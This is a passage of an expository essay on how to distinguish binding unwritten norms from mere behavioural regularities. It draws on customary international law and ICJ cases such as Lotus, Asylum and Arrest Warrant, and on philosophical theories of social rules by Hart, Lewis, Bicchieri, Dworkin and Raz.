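# Telling Binding Unwritten Norms Apart from Behavioral Regularities

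## What is the difference between a binding norm and a regularity, and why is it hard to see?

States treat visiting heads of state in regular ways, but the law requires only some of them. The host rolls out a red carpet, and its prosecutors bring no charges against the visitor, even if they have evidence of a crime. Someone who knew only what happened at a few hundred state visits would see both patterns and have no reason to rank one above the other. The International Law Commission (2022), the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, gives the red carpet as an example of a courtesy that states perform without any sense of legal obligation, so repeating it does not create a duty. But a serving head of state has a legal right to immunity from prosecution abroad, and a host that ignores it breaks the law.

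A dispute between Djibouti and France shows how close a binding norm and a regularity can be. In May 2005 the president of Djibouti was in Paris on an official visit when a French investigating judge sent a fax to his embassy, inviting him to appear at her office at 9:30 the next morning as a witness in a criminal case. Djibouti took France to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the court in The Hague that settles disputes between states. In its judgment, *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the Court treated the immunity of heads of state as "firmly established". It found that France had not violated that immunity, because the president was free to decline and so the fax was not "a constraining act of authority". The judge had, however, sent the invitation by fax at such short notice, and had bypassed the foreign ministry, although French law requires such requests to go through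 it. The Court found that she had not observed the courtesies due to a foreign head of state and that France owed an apology, but it did not find that these lapses broke international law.

Some rules about politeness are binding law rather than mere courtesy. In the same judgment, the ICJ held that customary law obliges a host to protect the honor and dignity of a visiting head of state. So the subject matter of a pattern is a poor guide to whether it is binding.

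The reasons behind a pattern are a better guide, but an onlooker can't see them. Suppose a prosecutor has evidence against a visiting president and doesn't bring charges. Perhaps nobody in that office has ever charged a foreign leader and the idea doesn't come up. The government may want to spare a guest embarrassment, may want the gas contract the guest has come to sign, or may fear the guest's army. A treaty between the two countries may forbid the prosecution. Or the prosecutor's superiors may believe that international law forbids it even without a treaty. The record is the same in every case. An onlooker can distinguish these reasons only by seeing who still refrains when circumstances change, such as when the contract lapses, the army withdraws, or the treaty ends.

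Head-of-state immunity is also hard to observe because it forbids something, and states comply with a prohibition mostly by not acting. The use of carpets, by contrast, can be seen in photographs. The International Law Commission warns that for prohibitions there may be little affirmative conduct to find, and that an omission counts only if the state was conscious of refraining.

### Customary international law and its two elements

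Customary international law is unwritten law between states that arises from a general practice accepted as law. A customary rule binds all states without their signature, except any state that objected clearly and persistently while the rule was forming. Regional and local customs bind only the states that share them. According to a Peace Palace Library guide, custom develops in a more informal and decentralized way than treaties do. It has no adoption date or official wording, so someone always has to work out afterwards whether a rule exists and what it requires.

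The standard formula is in Article 38(1)(b) of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, which requires the Court to apply "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". The article also lists treaties and general principles of law, with judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars as subsidiary aids. The wording dates from the 1920 statute of the Court's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice (ICJ, 2019). Read literally, it is slightly backwards, because it treats custom as evidence of practice, whereas lawyers look at practice to find out whether there is a custom. Critics have long called the drafting imprecise, but nearly everyone accepts that it captures the two things to look for, a general practice and its acceptance as law.

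The first element is practice, meaning what states do, say and sometimes refrain from doing. It must be consistent and general, which means widespread and representative enough, but there is no minimum duration. The second element, *opinio juris*, is acceptance of the practice as law, or a sense of legal right or obligation. Rights matter here because states also act on what they believe the law permits, and a permission is even harder to infer from conduct than a duty is.

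In the International Law Commission's account, a binding norm requires both practice and acceptance as law. Practice without that acceptance is a non-binding usage, however widespread and consistent, and a belief without practice behind it is "mere aspiration". One has to establish each element separately, so one cannot infer a sense of obligation from regular conduct.

The Commission also lists motives that lawyers have to distinguish from a sense of legal obligation: comity (courtesy between states that none of them regards as legally owed), political expediency, convenience, performing a treaty obligation because the treaty requires it, and complying with domestic law. Considerations like these prevent a practice from producing a customary rule only if they are its sole motive. A government that spares a visiting president partly because it believes the law requires this, and partly because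 it wants the gas, can still be acting out of a sense of obligation. A state has no mind to examine, so lawyers have to infer that sense from what its officials put on record, under rules of evidence that the Commission has also tried to set out.

### Who decides, and why no text settles it

The ICJ identifies custom when states bring it a dispute that depends on custom. National courts do too, often with less practice, as do government legal advisers when they have to decide whether to protest a neighboring state's actions. The Commission has worked on the method for identifying custom. According to its summary, *Identification of customary international law*, it took up the topic in 2012 with the British lawyer Michael Wood as special rapporteur (the member who guides the work and drafts the text) and adopted sixteen conclusions in 2018. The UN General Assembly then "took note" of them,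 which is much weaker than enacting them.

Writing a rule down doesn't settle whether it is customary law. A treaty binds its parties as a treaty, but whether it also states a customary rule, for them and for all other states, is a separate question. The treaty may have recorded an existing custom, completed the formation of an emerging one, led to a new practice that states later accepted as law, or done none of these. The same rule appearing in many treaties doesn't prove a custom, and a resolution of an international organization cannot create one by itself. The Commission says the weight of its own findings depends above all on how states receive them.

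The law of immunity offers a recent example. On May 15, 2026, the Commission adopted draft articles on the immunity of state officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction, after almost twenty years that Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026) describes as full of heated debate. The most heated disagreement concerns functional immunity, which covers official acts and continues after an official leaves office, rather than the personal immunity of a serving head of state. One article removes functional immunity for a list of crimes that includes genocide, torture and war crimes. That article could record existing custom or propose what the law should become, and the Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026) raises this question in its subtitle, "Codification or Progressive Development?" Readers can't tell from the adopted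 text, because the answer depends on what states do and accept.

The drafters faced the same problem in much smaller matters. The articles now say that a state "should" invoke immunity in writing, instead of "shall", because some governments worried that a mandatory rule might not match custom. Fife (2026) explains the change in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, the statement with which the chair of the drafting committee presented the articles.

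### Regularities, norms and expectations

Outside law, the distinction needs more general definitions. A regularity is a pattern of behavior that most members of a group show in a given situation, whatever its cause. A norm is a standard that members of a group treat as required, permitted or forbidden, not merely as usual. A norm can produce a regularity, but many regularities arise without one. A norm can also exist where people follow it inconsistently.

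Two kinds of belief help distinguish a binding norm from a regularity. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others will do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. A protocol officer who orders a carpet because every capital has one is acting on an empirical expectation. If the officer also believes that other governments would think leaving it out wrongs the guest, the officer has a normative expectation too. Imagining a departure from the pattern shows the difference, because people with only an empirical expectation would be surprised, while those with a normative one would think they had grounds for complaint.

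By this measure many diplomatic courtesies are norms. The ICJ said that France "owed" Djibouti an apology, which implies an obligation rather than a mere habit. So there are two boundaries, one between habits and norms, and another between norms that a group treats as law and those that it treats as good manners or something else. *Opinio juris* marks the second boundary. It is narrower than a normative expectation because it requires acceptance of a practice *as law*, and the Commission looks for that acceptance both in the states that follow the practice and in those in a position to react to it. Philosophers and social scientists have rival theories of what makes any norm binding, legal or otherwise.

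### Two ways to get it wrong

An observer can mistake a habit for an obligation. A court that made this mistake about red carpets would hold a government liable for not rolling one out at the airport. That example is trivial, but the mistake is serious when more is at stake, because custom binds even states that never signed anything. A state that had been generous for years would then be obliged to continue.

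The opposite mistake is to miss an obligation because people often break it. Here the International Law Commission relies on the ICJ's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The Court held that practice need not be completely consistent, but that other states should generally have treated departures from the rule as breaches of it. If a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule, its attitude tends "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the defence is valid.

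More data can't eliminate both errors if the data only record how often people do something. Let *f* be the share of occasions on which states follow a pattern, and suppose an observer declares a norm whenever *f* reaches some threshold *t*. For diplomatic ceremony, *f* is close to 1; the ICJ has remarked that states perform many such acts "almost invariably". For a rule that states regularly violate, *f* is lower. If *t* is low enough to include the violated rule, it also includes ceremony, which isn't binding. If *t* is high enough to exclude ceremony, it also excludes the rule. Every choice of *t* therefore produces at least one of the two errors, however accurately *f* is measured. Frequency still matters for custom, since without a discernible pattern there is no general practice and hence no rule.

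A count of conduct alone can miss evidence of a binding norm, as a case now before a court in New York shows. American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on January 3, 2026, and he has since been held in a Brooklyn jail on drug trafficking charges. Ammon News' *Venezuela's Maduro asserts immunity, urges US judge to dismiss charges* (2026) reports that in September he asked the judge to dismiss the case on the ground that he is the head of a sovereign country. Prosecutors asked the court again on November 30 to reject the motion, according to La Verdad's *Fiscalía de Nueva York pide de nuevo rechazar inmunidad de Maduro* (2026). A count of conduct would treat the episode as evidence against immunity, but the American reply suggests that the norm exists. La Prensa's *Estados Unidos rechaza la inmunidad de Maduro* (2026) reports the United States' position that Maduro has no immunity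 and that Venezuela has not claimed it for him. Arguing that Venezuela has not claimed immunity makes sense only if there is an immunity to claim.

It is uncertain whether immunity applies only if someone claims it. The Commission's 2025 report, *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*, records the special rapporteur's view that it does not depend on a claim. A year later, Fife reported a suggestion in the drafting committee that a claim may sometimes be necessary, and the committee judged the legal effects of claiming or not claiming immunity too unsettled for a new provision. So people can agree that the rule exists and still disagree about what it covers. One side's pleading also doesn't settle how the seizure will affect the rule. Conduct that departs from the rule can be a plain breach, the start of an exception, or a sign that the rule is changing, and which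 of these it turns out to be depends a good deal on how other governments respond.

### Binding is not the same as justified

Calling a norm binding in a group means that its members treat it as binding, not that the norm is good. Immunity is a useful example because so many people find it hard to accept.

In 2000 a Belgian investigating judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, on charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity over speeches said to have incited racial hatred. The Congo sued, and in *Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002) the ICJ found by thirteen votes to three that Belgium had violated a legal obligation. The Court's reasoning, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces in *ICJ, Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Belgium*, treats whether custom allowed an exception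 as a question of fact. The judges examined national legislation, the few decisions of higher national courts and the statutes of international tribunals. They found no customary exception that would let a national court try a serving foreign minister for such crimes, and the gravity of the crimes did not change what states had accepted.

The Court insisted that immunity does not mean impunity. A minister's own country can prosecute him or waive his immunity, a foreign court with jurisdiction can try a former minister for some acts, and certain international courts can try even a serving one. Christine Van den Wyngaert, the judge Belgium had appointed for the case, replied in dissent that these routes were "highly hypothetical" and that in practice immunity does lead to impunity. The Congo had not prosecuted Yerodia itself. Her objection may well be right, and that would be a reason to want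 a different rule, but a rule with bad results can still be in force, and the Court was deciding whether this one was. People also make the opposite mistake, treating a rule that would be an improvement as one that states have already accepted. Critics suspect that the Commission made this mistake in its list of exceptions.

A machine that learns from observed behavior has the same problem as the person watching state visits. If its data record only what people did, it can mistake a common habit for a duty, or miss a real duty because people often breach it, and more data of the same kind will not help. Even a machine that identified a group's norms perfectly would not know from this whether the group is right to treat them as binding.

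## What makes an unwritten rule more than a shared habit?

If a norm binds a group because its members treat it as binding, we need to explain what it means to treat a norm as binding. Philosophers have given several answers and disagree about ordinary cases. For example, a rule that everyone follows but most people secretly dislike is a norm on some accounts but not on others.

### Habits, rules and criticism

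The usual starting point is *The Concept of Law* (1961), by the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In its opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, Hart imagines a group whose members all drink tea at breakfast or go to the cinema every week. The English of his day also had a rule that a man must take off his hat in church. Someone who recorded only behavior would find a regularity in all three cases, but people said that a man "must" take off his hat, not that anyone must go to the cinema.

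In a later chapter, *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart gives three differences between a group habit and a social rule. First, breaking a rule draws criticism, and threatening to break it draws pressure to conform, whereas someone who skips the cinema on Saturday need not face either. Second, people regard the criticism as legitimate because they think the departure is itself a good reason for it, and most of those criticized agree. Third, at least some members treat the behavior as a standard for the whole group. Chess players have views about how everyone should move the queen, while cinema-goers need not even know that their neighbors go too. Hart calls this third feature the internal aspect of rules, and the outlook of someone who accepts the standard the internal point of view.

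Legitimacy matters because people can suffer for deviating even when no rule binds them. A gunman, for example, can make people hand over their wallets very regularly. Some legal theorists left out legitimacy and held that a rule is a prediction that others will probably punish deviation. Hart replies that this may describe a rule as a spectator sees it, but a judge who punishes a thief treats the broken rule as the reason for the punishment and isn't predicting his own behavior.

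Hart argues that a rule requires a critical attitude, which people show by criticizing others and themselves, demanding conformity, and admitting that criticism of them was fair. He considers a feeling of being bound neither necessary nor sufficient. This makes his account useful for studying states, since a state has no feelings but its government can protest, make demands and apologize. Hart gives no minimum number of people who must have the attitude, and compares the question to how many hairs a man may have and still be bald.

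A rule can also cover cases that haven't happened yet, which a habit can't do. Hart imagines a king, Rex, whose subjects have obeyed him for years. When Rex dies and his son gives his first order, nobody has a habit of obeying the son. If the order is already law, it is because people accepted a rule about who succeeds Rex. Similarly, a new foreign minister has immunity abroad on the first day in office, before any foreign court has had a chance to respect it.

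### Does a convention already oblige?

The American philosopher David Lewis tried to explain a large class of social regularities without using the word "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates his theory with two people who want to have dinner together and can't confer. They don't care whether they eat at Luigi's or Fabio's, as long as they end up in the same place.

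| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B goes to Luigi's. A's expected payoff is *p* at Luigi's and 1 − *p* at Fabio's, so A should choose Luigi's whenever *p* is above one half. If they have met at Luigi's every Friday for a year, each puts the probability that the other will go there close to 1, so they will meet there again and continue to expect each other there.

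In *Convention* (1969), Lewis turned this into a definition. A regularity *R* in a recurring situation is a convention in a population if the following hold:

1. Everyone follows *R*.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow *R*.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. If all but one of them follow *R*, everyone prefers that the last one follow it too.
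5. There is an alternative, *R′*, that nobody could follow together with *R*, and everyone would have the same preference about *R′* if all but one followed that instead.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions. The fifth condition excludes eating and breathing, which are universal but have no workable alternative. Driving on the right qualifies because driving on the left would work just as well.

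None of the five conditions mentions an obligation, but Lewis argued that one tends to follow from them. Once a convention exists, you know that others expect and want you to conform, and you want to conform yourself. Other things being equal, you ought to do what satisfies both your own preferences and other people's, so you ought to conform. People who see you deviate will think you are acting against everyone's interests, including your own, and will tend to reproach or distrust you.

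The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that rational people could keep up a convention of Lewis's kind without thinking of it as a norm or enforcing it. This seems right. The two diners could meet at Luigi's for years, and if B went to Fabio's one Friday, A might be puzzled without feeling wronged. Amadae (2011), in *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention*, also objects that Lewis's "ought" reduces to satisfying preferences, so an agent guided only by it has no reason to keep a rule once breaking it would satisfy those preferences better.

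The difference between a rule and a habit hardly matters in a pure coordination problem, where nobody gains by deviating, but it matters a lot when somebody does. In an example from the economist Robert Sugden, two academics swap houses for a sabbatical, and each would find it easier to leave the other's house a mess. Suppose they get 2 points each if both keep things clean and 1 each if neither does, while someone who leaves a mess and comes home to a clean house gets 3 and the other gets 0. Leaving a mess then scores higher whatever the other person does. Now suppose that someone who leaves a mess when the other person has been careful loses *k* points through guilt or angry phone calls. If *k* is greater than 1, the messy person's score of 3 − *k* is less than 2, so it is best to be careful as long as the other person is. Two careless academics still have no reason to change, so both outcomes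 are now stable. A theory of norms has to explain what turns a conflict of interest into a coordination problem in this way.

### Expectations about what others think

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from shared habits by the beliefs and preferences behind them. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she counts a behavioral rule as a social norm if enough people know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions: they expect enough others to follow it (the empirical expectation), and they believe enough others think they ought to follow it and may be ready to punish them if they don't (the normative expectation). Carrying an umbrella in the rain is common, but it is not a social norm because people do it whatever their neighbors do or think.

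An observer can test a pattern of behavior by changing what people believe about others and seeing whether they act differently. If people stop as soon as they learn that others have stopped, but don't care what others approve of, the pattern is closer to a convention. If they carry on whatever they believe about others, it is a habit or a personal conviction. Bicchieri also argues that a norm can exist without being followed, since people can be ready to follow a rule if others would, even when they see nobody doing it.

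Her conditions concern what people believe about each other, and those beliefs can be wrong. Suppose 70 of the 100 men in a congregation privately think the hat rule is silly. Each doubter takes his hat off and keeps his doubts to himself because he believes most of the others would disapprove if he didn't. Every Sunday he sees 99 bare heads and perhaps hears someone tell off a visitor, so he concludes that about 90 of the others support the rule. The scolder may be another doubter who wants to look respectable. His conditions for conforming are met, so each doubter conforms, and his bare head helps mislead everyone else. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The rule can survive as long as the 70 don't find out about each other.

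In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most of the young married men they studied in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did too. Correcting that belief made them more willing to help their wives look for work. Since their own opinions were already favorable, the change is good evidence that their preference was conditional on what they thought other men believed.

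Some lawyers have taken up this approach. In *Proving Customary Norms*, Mattei-Gentili (2026) argues that *opinio juris* consists of normative expectations rather than a belief that the conduct is already law, partly to avoid a circularity in the usual account. He also distinguishes these norms from Lewis's conventions, which can arise from strategic interaction without anyone thinking about what others ought to do.

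Bicchieri's account requires people to have beliefs about other people's beliefs, but young children correct others for breaking rules before they are very good at forming such beliefs. Her conditions also base the "ought" on what people think others think, so the men in the congregation could all be deferring to an opinion that nobody holds.

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define a norm as a cluster of normative attitudes that people actually hold, such as the judgment that one must do something and the readiness to resent people who don't. A principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of the members have the corresponding attitudes, and a significant proportion know this. Whether people follow the principle isn't part of the definition. Gilbert's example of the thank-you note shows why one might leave compliance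 out. A social circle may agree that guests should write to their hosts after a dinner party, though hardly anyone still does. That isn't a convention on Lewis's account, but it is easy to recognize as a norm.

The hat rule is harder for them to classify. If only 30 of the 100 men support it, it is a norm only if 30 is a significant proportion. If none of them supports it, there is no norm, only a shared mistaken belief that one exists. Bicchieri would call it a norm in both cases. Her answer is more useful for predicting what happens to a man who keeps his hat on, because he gets the same glares either way, while theirs is more useful for finding out what the congregation wants. Neither account quite matches customary international law, where a belief without practice is only an aspiration.

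### Is the practice the rule?

Hart's account became known as the practice theory of rules because it identifies a group's rule with what its members do and how they regard it. In *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1972) objected that people can agree on a rule in two different ways. The churchgoers think they have a duty to take off their hats only because there is a practice of doing so. They also think they have a duty not to lie, but they would think so even if most people lied. Dworkin calls the hat rule conventional morality and the rule against lying concurrent morality. Both have Hart's marks, since people mostly conform, cite "the rule", and condemn those who break it. But someone who condemns a lie isn't appealing to the fact that others condemn lying.

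Dworkin thought the practice theory failed even for the rule that men take off their hats in church. If a congregation agrees about grown men but splits evenly over whether baby boys may wear bonnets, it has no common practice about babies, so on the practice theory it has no rule about them either. Yet both sides claim to know what the rule requires. Dworkin concludes that a practice helps to justify a rule instead of constituting it. Once men generally bare their heads, keeping a hat on gives offense and disappoints expectations, and those are good grounds for a duty. The duty may be broader or narrower than the practice, and there may be no duty at all if the practice is pointless or insulting. Dworkin mentions the formal courtesies men used to extend to women, which most people thought women had a right to but some found insulting.

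Hart accepted the first objection and narrowed his theory, giving up the claim to explain morality. *In Defense of the Practice Theory* quotes his later formula, which covers only rules where "the general conformity of a group" is part of its members' reasons for accepting them. But he thought Dworkin was wrong to require good grounds for a social rule, since societies have accepted vicious ones, such as rules that keep people of a certain color out of public parks. People may accept a rule out of deference to tradition or a wish to belong, and some do so knowing that it is wrong.

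On this point Hart's account works better, at least for an observer who wants to know which rules a group has, because that observer has to be able to report a bad rule. Dworkin's bonnet example is harder for Hart. Churchgoers who agree that men must take off their hats may disagree about whether baby boys must take off their bonnets. Governments also argue about what a rule of immunity covers while agreeing that it exists, and a record of their shared practice won't settle the disagreement. One can say that the hat rule is clear for grown men and unsettled for babies, which is roughly how Hart treated uncertainty in legal rules. Dworkin would answer that the parents who disagree think the other side is wrong, not that the rule is unsettled.

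Hart's former student Joseph Raz made a different objection in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). For Raz, a rule is a kind of reason for action, while a practice is only a fact about what people do. He imagines a community where nearly everyone believes that mothers should breast-feed their babies. Most do, and people reproach those who don't. This seems to meet all of Hart's criteria for a rule, yet the members may not think they have one. They just agree that there is a good reason to breast-feed. According to Raz, a rule is also a reason to disregard some of the reasons on the other side. A man who merely has a reason to take off his hat can weigh it against the draft on his head, but if there is a rule that he take it off, he isn't supposed to consider the draft.

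Part of this objection concerns whether a practice can give anyone a real reason to act. A defender of Hart can set that part aside, because Hart was explaining what it is for a group to *have* a rule, which an outsider can describe without endorsing the rule. The breast-feeding case is a stronger objection because it suggests that an observer who follows Hart will find rules where there are only popular opinions. Observers can partly avoid this mistake by noting which excuses people accept. "It was inconvenient" may be a good excuse when people merely share a reason to do something, but it usually isn't when they have a rule.

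Others have tried to repair Hart's account of the internal point of view, which is widely thought to be underdeveloped, as Pettit (2018) notes in *Social Norms and the Internal Point of View*. Perry (2012), in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, argues that Hart described the attitude too broadly and was wrong to require general behavior as well. In Perry's theory, a society has a rule when its members *accept* that people ought to do something, whether or not they believe it. Acceptance works like belief but doesn't require it, much as a juror can presume a defendant innocent while privately suspecting otherwise. This would fit the 70 doubters in the congregation. It may also suit governments, which can adopt and act on a legal position that some of their own officials think is mistaken.

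### Norms without beliefs

All these theories require observers to identify something in people's minds, but theorists disagree about what it is. The disagreement has stalled research on animals. Chimpanzees sometimes intervene to stop infanticide, for example, but whether that shows a norm depends on whether norms require an explicit rule, a shared intention or only a certain kind of feeling. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (2022), Westra and Andrews propose starting with observable behavior. They define a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". Social maintenance means any response by others to conformity or deviation, such as a blow, a cold look or praise, that gives individuals an incentive to conform.

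In the dry season, animals on the savannah may all drink at the same water hole. An animal that wanders off goes thirsty, but the others do nothing about it. The drought explains both the pattern and the thirst, so this is not a normative regularity. It would be one if the herd chased back any animal that tried a second pool, and the animals stayed at the first one for that reason. Anagnou and Salge (2026) turn this idea into a test in *In Search of Machine Normativity*: whether the regularity disappears when members can no longer reward or punish each other. Animals with only one water hole would keep drinking there. If a regularity persists in some other group, one still has to ask whether members' reactions maintained it earlier, because people can go on following a norm that nobody enforces any more.

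Westra and Andrews also suggest how to detect a prohibition, which is hard to observe because people rarely do what is forbidden. If adults strike a child who writes with the left hand and make the child use the right, writing with the left hand is probably forbidden. When a prohibition is so strong that nobody breaks it, one can compare similar communities. If left-handers are common in one town and almost absent in the next, the second town may have a norm against left-handedness even if no one has seen anybody enforce it. The comparison is only suggestive, since the towns may differ in some other way.

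The definition lets in some odd cases, such as the race among trading firms to react to price changes faster than their rivals. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fiber-optic cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Each firm keeps up because its rivals' speed costs it money, so in a sense the firms maintain the pattern socially, but a slow firm hasn't broken any norm. Anagnou and Salge, who want a definition they can apply to groups of language models, therefore add that similar communities must be able to settle on different regularities. Sharecropping meets this condition. In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The trading race doesn't meet it, because it always leads toward the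 highest speed that technology allows. However, the condition would also exclude a strictly enforced prohibition on killing if every community in similar conditions arrived at the same one.

A gang that beats shopkeepers until they pay protection money also maintains a regularity by reacting to deviation. If the gang and the shopkeepers form one community, the payments seem to count as a normative regularity, even though the shopkeepers consider them robbery. Hart's requirement that people see the criticism as legitimate excludes this case, but only by making the distinction depend on people's attitudes again.

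### What to look for

The table lists what an observer would look for under each account and shows the results for three of the examples. In the first example, neither diner would reproach the other for going elsewhere.

| Account | What to look for | Dinner at Luigi's | Hats off, though most privately object | Thank-you notes approved of but rarely sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social rule (Hart) | Criticism of deviation that people accept as fair | No | Yes, if they accept the criticism | No, too few conform |
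| Convention (Lewis) | Stable mutual expectations and a workable alternative | Yes | No, most would prefer less conformity | No, too few conform |
| Social norm (Bicchieri) | Behavior that changes when beliefs about others change | No | Yes | Yes, if guests would write when others did |
| Normative attitudes (Brennan and colleagues) | What members think, and know that others think | No | Only if enough members support it and others know | Yes |
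| Normative regularity (Westra and Andrews) | Reactions that keep people conforming | No | Yes | No, too few conform |

Some of this evidence is unavailable when the group consists of states. Researchers can't survey governments about their private views or rerun a diplomatic crisis with different expectations. They depend mostly on what governments do and say when one of them departs from a pattern or seems about to. These reactions can show that a pattern is more than a habit, but not that it is law, because a breach of courtesy, such as failing to provide a red carpet for a visiting president, may also cause resentment and lead to an apology.

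## How have international courts separated custom from habit, courtesy and convenience?

Since the 1920s, international judges have had to distinguish a sense of legal duty from courtesy, habit and self-interest, usually because one state in a lawsuit claimed that a pattern of behavior was custom. Six decisions supplied most of the tests lawyers still use, including those in the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions.

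### The *Lotus* and the meaning of restraint

On August 2, 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas in the Aegean. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and the captain of the collier. A Turkish court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds for manslaughter, and gave the Turkish captain a slightly heavier sentence.

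France argued that only the state whose flag a ship flies may prosecute its officers over a collision at sea. The two governments agreed to put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. France relied partly on a regularity in past practice. Criminal courts had rarely dealt with such collisions, and France said that the prosecutions that did occur took place in the flag state. France took this regularity as tacit consent to a rule.

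The Court replied in 1927 that the pattern, even if real, would show only that states had often refrained from prosecuting, not that they "recognized themselves as being obliged to do so". There could be a custom only if states had refrained because they were conscious of a duty. A prosecutor may have other reasons not to act, such as being unable to get hold of a foreign officer, finding negligence at sea hard to prove, or being glad to leave the case to someone else.

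The judges then looked at what had happened when states did not refrain from prosecuting. In two earlier cases, Italian and Belgian courts had taken criminal proceedings over collisions in which France and Germany, respectively, had an interest. Neither France nor Germany seems to have protested. The Court thought they probably would have if they had really believed that the proceedings violated international law.

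A little arithmetic shows why two missing protests can count for more than a great many missing prosecutions. Let *a* be the probability that a state refrains from prosecuting if it feels bound to, and *b* the probability that it refrains if it has only other reasons. After *n* independent cases of restraint,

odds of a duty afterwards = odds beforehand × (*a*/*b*)ⁿ

If the other reasons are strong enough to make *b* equal to *a*, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, whether *n* is ten or a thousand. Now suppose that a government protests 80 percent of the time when it thinks a foreign prosecution is illegal, and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. One silence then multiplies the odds that governments believed in the rule by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and two silences multiply them by about 0.05. These percentages are invented, but whatever the percentages, evidence changes the odds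 only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other.

Doubt about motives also hurt France because the Court held that it could not presume restrictions on the independence of states. France therefore had to prove that a rule prohibited the prosecution, and Turkey didn't have to find a rule that permitted it. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. One of the six dissenters, the American judge John Bassett Moore, objected only to an article of the Turkish penal code connected with the case. He agreed that no rule reserved such prosecutions to the flag state, so the majority on that question was seven to five.

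The Dutch judge Bernard Loder objected to this use of silence. He wrote that the absence of diplomatic quarrels over some countries' laws can't show that international law has changed, because states quarrel only when somebody applies such a law. That is a good reason to ignore silence about a statute no one has used, but it has less force against the Italian and Belgian cases, where courts had taken proceedings. Even then, a government may let a case pass because the stakes are low.

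### Asylum and political expediency

On October 3, 1948, the Peruvian government put down a military rebellion, and the next day it outlawed the party it held responsible. The party's leader, Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, apparently hid in the country for three months before taking refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia classified him as a political refugee and asked Peru to guarantee his safe departure. Peru refused, and the dispute became the International Court of Justice's *Asylum Case* (1950).

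Colombia relied partly on treaties and partly on a custom that it said was peculiar to Latin America. Under this custom, the state granting asylum could decide by itself whether the refugee's offence was political, and the local government had to accept the decision. As evidence, Colombia listed many cases in which embassies had granted asylum and governments had respected it.

The ICJ held that Colombia had to prove a "constant and uniform usage" that expressed a right of the state granting asylum and a duty of the local state. Colombia's list of cases showed that governments had tolerated asylum, but not that embassies had claimed the right to make the final decision on the nature of the offence, or that governments had given way because they felt obliged to. The Court also found many contradictions in states' actions and official views, and thought political expediency had heavily influenced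 the practice. Since the practice was inconsistent anyway, the case is weaker authority on motives than lawyers sometimes suggest.

The ICJ's remarks on safe departure are a clearer example because the Court accepted that a regular practice existed. An embassy that takes in a refugee usually asks at once for permission to get him out of the country, without waiting for the local government to demand that he leave. The Court explained this by the interests of both sides. The ambassador doesn't want the refugee to stay for years, and the government is often happy to see a political opponent go abroad. These shared interests were enough to explain the practice, so it didn't oblige any government to grant permission.

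Peru's case was unusual because letting Haya de la Torre leave went against Peru's interest in putting him on trial. To show a customary duty, Colombia would have needed to point to earlier governments that wanted to keep a refugee but let him go because they thought they had to.

Peru and Colombia each produced official documents in which the other government had contradicted what it was now arguing. Peru cited a 1937 report by an advisory committee of the Colombian foreign ministry, and Colombia cited communiqués that Peru's foreign ministry had issued in October 1948. The Court gave none of these documents decisive weight.

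### Passage with and without permission

Until 1954 Portugal held a strip of coast at Daman, in western India, and two inland enclaves, Dadra and Nagar-Aveli. To govern the enclaves it had to send people and goods across land that belonged first to Britain and then to India. In July 1954 insurgents overthrew Portuguese authority in Dadra. India suspended all passage, and Portugal sued.

In *Right of Passage over Indian Territory* (1960), the International Court of Justice examined the traffic category by category. Private persons, civil officials and ordinary goods had crossed freely for more than 125 years, subject to routine controls, and this continued unchanged when India became independent. Some interruptions had occurred, such as a ban on the transit of goods during the Second World War and occasional bans on liquor, but each interruption had a clearly defined scope and purpose. The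 Court rejected India's objection that two states were too few to have a custom of their own, and held that both sides had accepted the practice as law.

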